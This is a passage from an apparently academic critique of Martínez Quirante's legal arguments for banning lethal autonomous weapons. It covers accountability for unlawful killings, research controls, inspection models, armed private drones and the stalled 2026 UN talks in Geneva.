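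She could answer that deaths per campaign are the wrong measure. She warns that autonomous weapons would give governments more freedom to act without their citizens' knowledge, and Human Rights Watch reports the related worry that leaders would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. There might then be more wars, even if each caused fewer deaths. This is a serious reply to Arkin, but it relies on a prediction about consequences, so it cannot justify a ban that is meant to hold whatever the consequences are.

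She does not keep to the absolute position either. Later in the same chapter, she would allow research into "artificial intelligence with humanity", subject to preventive checks, if machines could absorb human values, imitate human thought, tell targets apart and make systems more humane. Elsewhere she would accept developing autonomous weapons for defence, on conditions that include human control or revocability and algorithms with "the basic characteristics of humanity". But she has already said that imitation is not judgment. If imitation is enough, she ought to support Arkin's work. The most coherent reading is that she would let researchers try to make machines more humane but leave the decision to kill to a person, though she never says this.

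### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Rodríguez Álvarez argues that the principle established at Nuremberg, that individuals answer for war crimes, restricts autonomous weapons more firmly than the Martens clause does. He writes that when civilians are the victims, it must be possible to hold some person responsible. The accountability gap is the claim that this would often be impossible with autonomous weapons.

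Martínez Quirante takes her account of the responsibility gap from Human Rights Watch. If a weapon attacks a wedding after classifying the guests as fighters, a court cannot convict the weapon. A crime requires a guilty mind as well as a prohibited act, and punishment would mean nothing to a machine. The officer who launched it is directly responsible only if he meant it to commit a crime. Programmers and manufacturers are even further from the event and probably didn't foresee it.

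There remains *command responsibility*, under which superiors answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles:

- The weapon cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for.
- The commander may not have had enough warning. It is unclear, for example, whether an unlawful attack by one robot should put officers on notice about every robot that runs the same software.
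- Nobody can punish a robot, and its speed may leave no time to prevent the attack.
- The commander must have had effective control, which a lost radio link or a software error can remove.

Victims would not have much more success with civil claims. In the United States, the law shields the armed forces from claims over combat or acts abroad, and largely protects contractors who build to the government's specifications. A scheme that paid victims without proof of fault would avoid these obstacles, but Human Rights Watch argues that compensation neither punishes the guilty nor deters others.

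Martínez Quirante responds to the claim that nobody would be fully responsible with "Deben serlo" ("They must be"). Her list of those responsible includes the political and military hierarchy that paid for the weapon and put it into action, as well as the researchers, programmers and manufacturers. She says that, at the very least, the responsibility of the public authority that promotes or acquires the technology must be clear. She discusses proposals to hold robots criminally liable, but favours the view of the Spanish criminal lawyer Gonzalo Quintero Olivares, who rejects them.

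Holding everyone responsible is difficult. Ximena Molinero Martínez, in an essay for the 2026 yearbook of CIDOB, a Barcelona research centre on international affairs, agrees that people must answer for these weapons and that existing law already applies, though it is incomplete. But she points out that a soldier who approves an attack may not know that the software is biased, and may have only seconds to check the target. If the law puts all the responsibility on states, she argues, it must also link those states to particular officials and officers. Otherwise the blame may fall on one individual, such as the programmer in charge of the project. A long list of possible defendants like Martínez Quirante's does not prevent this, because the most powerful people on it are best able to shift the blame.

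Martínez Quirante also rejects obedience to orders as a defence for anyone who knows, or should know, that they are helping to create or transfer a fully autonomous weapon. She cites the Nuremberg judgment, in which the judges wrote that crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". International law is less strict than she suggests. The statute of the International Criminal Court still allows the defence for some war crimes if the accused had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. A more basic problem with applying the principle to a laboratory is that the orders at Nuremberg were to commit crimes. An engineer whose government orders a lawful weapon doesn't need the defence, so removing it would make no difference unless the work became a crime.

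Martínez Quirante argues that research and development of lethal autonomous weapons should count as a clear sign of conspiracy. She wants states to create offences of conspiracy to commit genocide, or selective murder, "through synthetic beings with independence". The offences would cover weapons with strong AI built for non-defensive purposes. She models the proposal on American antitrust law, which punishes companies for conspiring to fix prices or divide up a market. She reasons that if conspiring against a market is a crime, conspiring to create something that could threaten the state should certainly be one too.

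The analogy with price-fixing fails because genocide requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and an engineer who works on target recognition will almost never have it. Companies that fix prices, by contrast, have agreed to do what the law forbids. It is also hard to see how a prosecutor would separate defensive purposes from others, given that she and Rodríguez Álvarez distrust states that call their research defensive. The offence also conflicts with the research she would permit, since the same laboratory could be working on both humane values and target selection.

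The Chemical Weapons Convention is a simpler model. It bans the development of chemical weapons and requires its members to make violations a crime, so prosecutors don't have to prove a plan for genocide. However, the crime in that treaty follows from the ban. Her conspiracy offence could help to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, but it gives states no independent reason to adopt one.

### Whether a gap that law can close supports a ban

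Martínez Quirante insists that all these people must be held responsible, which implies that the law can do this. A defender of the weapons could reply that legislators should then close the gap in responsibility instead of banning the weapons.

Much of the responsibility gap looks closable. A state could require a named officer to answer for every launch, much as Spanish law already requires public bodies to name who is responsible for an automated decision. It could also make it a crime to launch a weapon without understanding well enough what it is likely to attack. This would meet Human Rights Watch's objection to compensation schemes, because it would punish a person for their own decision and give other officers a reason to be careful. For the victims, Martínez Quirante could have used a rule from her own field, which requires Spanish public authorities to compensate people injured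 by a public service even when no official was at fault. However, a foreign victim of a military strike might struggle to use that rule.

Some harm would remain that even a careful officer could not have foreseen. The law already accepts that there may be nobody to convict when an ordinary missile's guidance fails and it hits a hospital. But the designers did not intend the guidance to fail, whereas they do intend an autonomous weapon to make choices that its users have not made in advance. As those choices become less predictable, it becomes less fair to punish anyone for them, and more deaths will occur for which nobody is punished.

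The accountability gap therefore supports a ban only on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict well enough to answer for, not on every weapon that selects its own targets. A simple radar-seeking munition may be predictable enough for a court to hold the officer who launched it responsible, even though the munition fails her test for delegation.

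## What she wants prohibited and how far governments have gone

Martínez Quirante wants states to control the laboratory as well as the battlefield. In the epilogue of the 2018 book, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez list seven measures for states to take at the same time:

1. Define clearly what a completely autonomous lethal system is.
2. Reaffirm that every weapon must respect international humanitarian law, always with sufficient human control.
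3. Sign treaties that ban research into completely autonomous systems and their development, on the model of nuclear and chemical weapons.
4. Sign treaties to verify that nobody is experimenting with such systems.
5. Sign treaties on whether autonomous weapons that do have human control comply with humanitarian law. These would build on article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review new weapons.
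6. Pass national laws that restrict such experiments in private laboratories, with administrative and criminal penalties.
7. Pass national laws that require AI laboratories to have inspectors and compliance officers.

The legal review would be pointless if every autonomous weapon were illegal, so Martínez Quirante and her co-authors are proposing to ban only completely autonomous systems and supervise the rest. This is less than the slogan "ban killer robots" suggests. The scope of the ban depends on the definition of complete autonomy, which they leave to states. If states adopted the definition in her 2021 chapter, under which nobody can stop the weapon after activation, any weapon with a working abort button would be exempt.

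### Control that begins at research

Martínez Quirante wants the law to intervene during research because she thinks waiting until afterwards would be too late. She and Rodríguez Álvarez base their proposals mainly on the precautionary principle and want regulators to assess the impact of experiments immediately. In her 2021 chapter, Martínez Quirante also quotes Boix Palop's suggestion that the traditional principle may be too weak for AI, because people who lost control of AI might never regain it.

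The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom she cites on other points, set out the standard objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is that precaution can't settle a choice in which every option is dangerous. If autonomous weapons might spare civilians, as Arkin hopes, then banning them is also a risk. Her best answer is that a mistaken ban is easier to correct than a mistaken decision to allow the weapons, because states can lift a ban but can't recall software that dozens of armies and armed groups have already copied.

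She also distrusts secrecy. Companies do much military research under classified contracts, which freedom-of-information laws don't cover, and they often win these contracts without open competition. (She puts the military share of American research at 80 per cent. Her figure is far too high, because defence takes roughly half of the federal research budget and companies pay for most American research.) She wants inspectors who can piece together a project that its sponsors have split among several laboratories to hide its purpose.

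She expects employees to reveal what inspectors miss. Her example is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google developed software to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter against it in 2018, some resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. She wants laws that protect and encourage people who report illegal work, and suggests in a footnote that the United Nations could guarantee new jobs for scientists who do so.

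But the work on Maven was legal, so a law protecting people who report illegal activity would not have covered the protesters. Other contractors took over the project, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Whistleblowers can help enforce a ban only after one exists.

### Inspecting software and inspecting uranium

Her model for international inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. She considers its work a success and cites the Nobel Peace Prize that the agency and its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, won in 2005.

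The IAEA's methods depend on nuclear material being physical. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make without large plants. Inspectors can weigh the material, seal the containers, film the storage halls and take dust samples that reveal undeclared work. Targeting software has no weight, and copying it leaves the original in place. Much of it also has civilian uses. A delivery robot, for example, has to recognise pedestrians. A legal drone may differ from an illegal one only in a setting that makes it wait for an operator's approval, and a soldier could change that setting after the inspectors leave.

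Nuclear law is also more lenient than her proposal. It restricts materials and weapons but leaves physicists free to study fission. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their bombs and exempts them from the inspections it requires of its other members. The five include the United States, Russia and China, whose work on autonomous weapons worries her most.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because the same techniques can serve medicine or war. States banned these weapons in 1972 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme. Even so, the ban made germ warfare something governments deny rather than defend. A ban on research into autonomous weapons might achieve about as much.

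The two authors admit that controls can fail. Martínez Quirante's chapter describes how the nuclear industry began to police itself after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and concedes that Fukushima showed it had not succeeded. The epilogue cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as evidence that a company and a regional government can defeat regulators by colluding. It overlooks the detail most relevant to weapons, which is that Volkswagen's software fully controlled emissions only when it recognised that a car was being tested. A drone could likewise be programmed to request approval during tests but not in war.

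Checking how armies use their weapons may be more practical. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, a founder of ICRAC, proposed that armed forces keep tamper-proof records of each attack, so that investigators could later confirm that a person had ordered it. Their proposal suits Martínez Quirante's theory better than laboratory inspections do, because a court could learn from the records who had exercised the discretion and what they knew at the time.

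### The exception for defence

In their book, Martínez Quirante and her co-author would ban "independent" weapons outright, from the experimental stage. They are less strict about other autonomous weapons, but their conditions are inconsistent. Martínez Quirante's own exception for defence requires either revocability or human control, while the jointly written epilogue would limit research to defensive uses that are always under meaningful human control. A defensive weapon that acts alone but has an off switch would therefore meet her condition but not the epilogue's. She also demands that the algorithms have human characteristics, which, taken literally, would rule out even the Phalanx.

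In their later chapter on AI and defence, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez warn again that "defence" can be a subterfuge, and add that states should allow no transfer between research on defensive systems and research on systems meant to kill people. They end by calling for a binding ban on research, development and use of any weapon without meaningful human control, this time with no exception for defence.

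Improvements in tracking serve both kinds of research, and purpose is a poor test of danger. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun is defensive because it guards a border, yet by Martínez Quirante's account it can detect enemy soldiers and shoot them without human intervention. The Phalanx is also defensive, but it fires at missiles. A rule based on whether a weapon targets people would separate the two, and inspectors could apply it without guessing at a government's intentions. The book uses the word "lethal" in a narrow sense that comes close to such a rule.

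### Armed drones in private hands

In her 2021 chapter, Martínez Quirante complains that campaigners ask states to ban autonomous weapons only for military purposes. She fears that Americans will claim a right to own them under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. She reads the Supreme Court's decisions in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) and *McDonald v. Chicago* (2010) as extending this right to any weapon people consider necessary for their safety, even an automatic or military one. She imagines the country's 300 million guns replaced by 300 million lethal drones that can fire without their owners pulling a trigger. People in other countries might then imitate the Americans.

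She misreads *Heller*. The court recognised a right to keep a handgun at home, but it accepted that governments may ban "dangerous and unusual weapons" and indicated that these could include military rifles such as the M-16. She herself cites a federal judge in Massachusetts who ruled in April 2018 that the state could ban AR-15 rifles, and she recommends the same approach to autonomous weapons. In October 2018, a month after the book came out, Congress made it illegal to operate a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration has authorised it. The penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation. Her 2021 chapter doesn't mention this law, which applies only to aircraft and doesn't ban owning an armed one.

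She also worries about the "castle doctrine", which lets people use lethal force against intruders in their homes. But American courts have long punished owners who rig a gun to fire at whoever opens a door. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the California Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man whose trap gun had shot a teenage burglar in the face. The judges reasoned that a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". Their reasoning is very close to her argument, and the case is a better American authority for it than federal pre-emption.

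Part of her warning is still valid. *Heller* protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has required gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition. Supporters of a ban could cite colonial New Jersey's 1771 ban on self-firing trap guns. But if millions of people bought armed drones before legislators acted, the owners could argue that the weapons were now in common use and therefore constitutionally protected. Using this point would strengthen her case for acting early.

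Her complaint about campaigners is now partly out of date. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* rejects autonomous killing in policing and border control as well as in war, although it doesn't single out private owners. Her choice of forum is a bigger problem. She calls the CCW the most suitable framework for regulating these weapons, but the convention applies to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A new CCW protocol would not cover a homeowner's drone, so she would still need national laws.

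### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Since 2023 the CCW's expert group has had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Netherlands, which chairs the group, wrote a draft called the "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. A year later Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring team, counted more than 70 (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The expert group agreed on its set of elements that same month.

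The convention's review conference, on 16–20 November 2026, had to decide whether to turn the elements into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested thirty days over two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

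Both plans failed within the week. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But all 128 members had to agree, and after an all-night session Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026) points out in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that this phrase leaves open both the instrument's content and its legal status. The expert group will continue until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

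The convention's record gives little reason to expect speed. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, puts its last new law on weapons 30 years ago. (States added a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing explosives left behind after a war.)

Very large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, have voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons. One resolution received 166 votes in December 2024, according to Diario Digital's *Preocupaciones crecen ante la expansión global de armas autónomas sin control humano* (2025). Another received 164 in December 2025, and a third received 163 on 29 October 2026. None of these votes was for a ban. In the 2025 resolution, 80/57, the General Assembly only notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons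 and regulate others. It asks the CCW's members to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations", but it cannot oblige them to do so.

### Spain, the United States, Russia and China

Spain has moved towards Martínez Quirante's position. In November 2017 its ambassador, Julio Herraiz, told the Geneva meeting that a human operator must always be involved when a system with some autonomy can use lethal force, and that responsibility should fall on the operator and on anyone who orders an illegal use. But he supported only voluntary steps such as exchanging information, which she and Rodríguez Álvarez called totally insufficient. In September 2025 Spain was among the 42 states ready to negotiate. But it was not one of the seven that proposed a protocol in 2026, and the campaign doesn't list it among the sponsors of the 2025 resolution. She and Rodríguez Álvarez met the defence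 minister, Margarita Robles, in 2025, though there is no evidence that they changed the government's policy.

The United States regulates its autonomous weapons through its own policy, a Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, that requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each target, and senior officials can authorise autonomous weapons after a review. American diplomats voted for the General Assembly's resolution in 2024 and against the one in 2025. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome in Geneva to American as well as Russian opposition. Russia has been the more consistent opponent and has long argued that states need no new rules.

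In the prologue to the 2018 book, Sharkey counts China among 26 states that had joined the call for a ban, but Chinese diplomats had supported banning only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human involvement throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. This description closely resembles Martínez Quirante's "independent" weapon. If a weapon must have all five features to be prohibited, a manufacturer can avoid the ban by adding an off switch, and her proposal risks a similar loophole wherever she defines the danger by its most extreme form.

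### Whether existing law is enough

States that oppose a treaty argue that humanitarian law already covers the problem. It forbids attacks on civilians and disproportionate harm whatever the weapon, and article 36 requires a legal review before a state adopts a new one. Commanders therefore already may not use an autonomous weapon where civilians are present if it cannot tell them from soldiers. These states add that a ban would also remove weapons that can make the distinction, which are lawful and perhaps safer. The United States made this last point in a 2018 paper for the expert group, giving examples such as munitions that disarm themselves and software that warns commanders about civilians nearby.

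Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez accept part of this argument, since one of their seven measures restates existing law. But humanitarian law sets out which results commanders must avoid and has few rules on how much control they must keep over a weapon. Each state also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and a system that keeps learning after its review is no longer the system the lawyers approved. States faced the same choice between relying on existing law and adding a ban in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers even though the general rule against unnecessary suffering arguably covered them already.

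Most governments now favour rules much like the less ambitious half of her list. The May 2025 draft of the rolling text describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. This definition is broader than hers from 2021 because it includes weapons that someone could still stop. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a more flexible standard than the operator she wants in charge during every attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is unconnected with ICRAC, also favours combining prohibitions with limits on other weapons. In August, ICRC (2026) explained that the aim was to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to prohibit all of them.

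Her proposals for laboratories have made almost no progress. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed the principle that their measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, which would make a broad ban on research hard to negotiate. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the national laws she wants, with risk assessments and outside supervision, but it exempts systems exclusively for military use.
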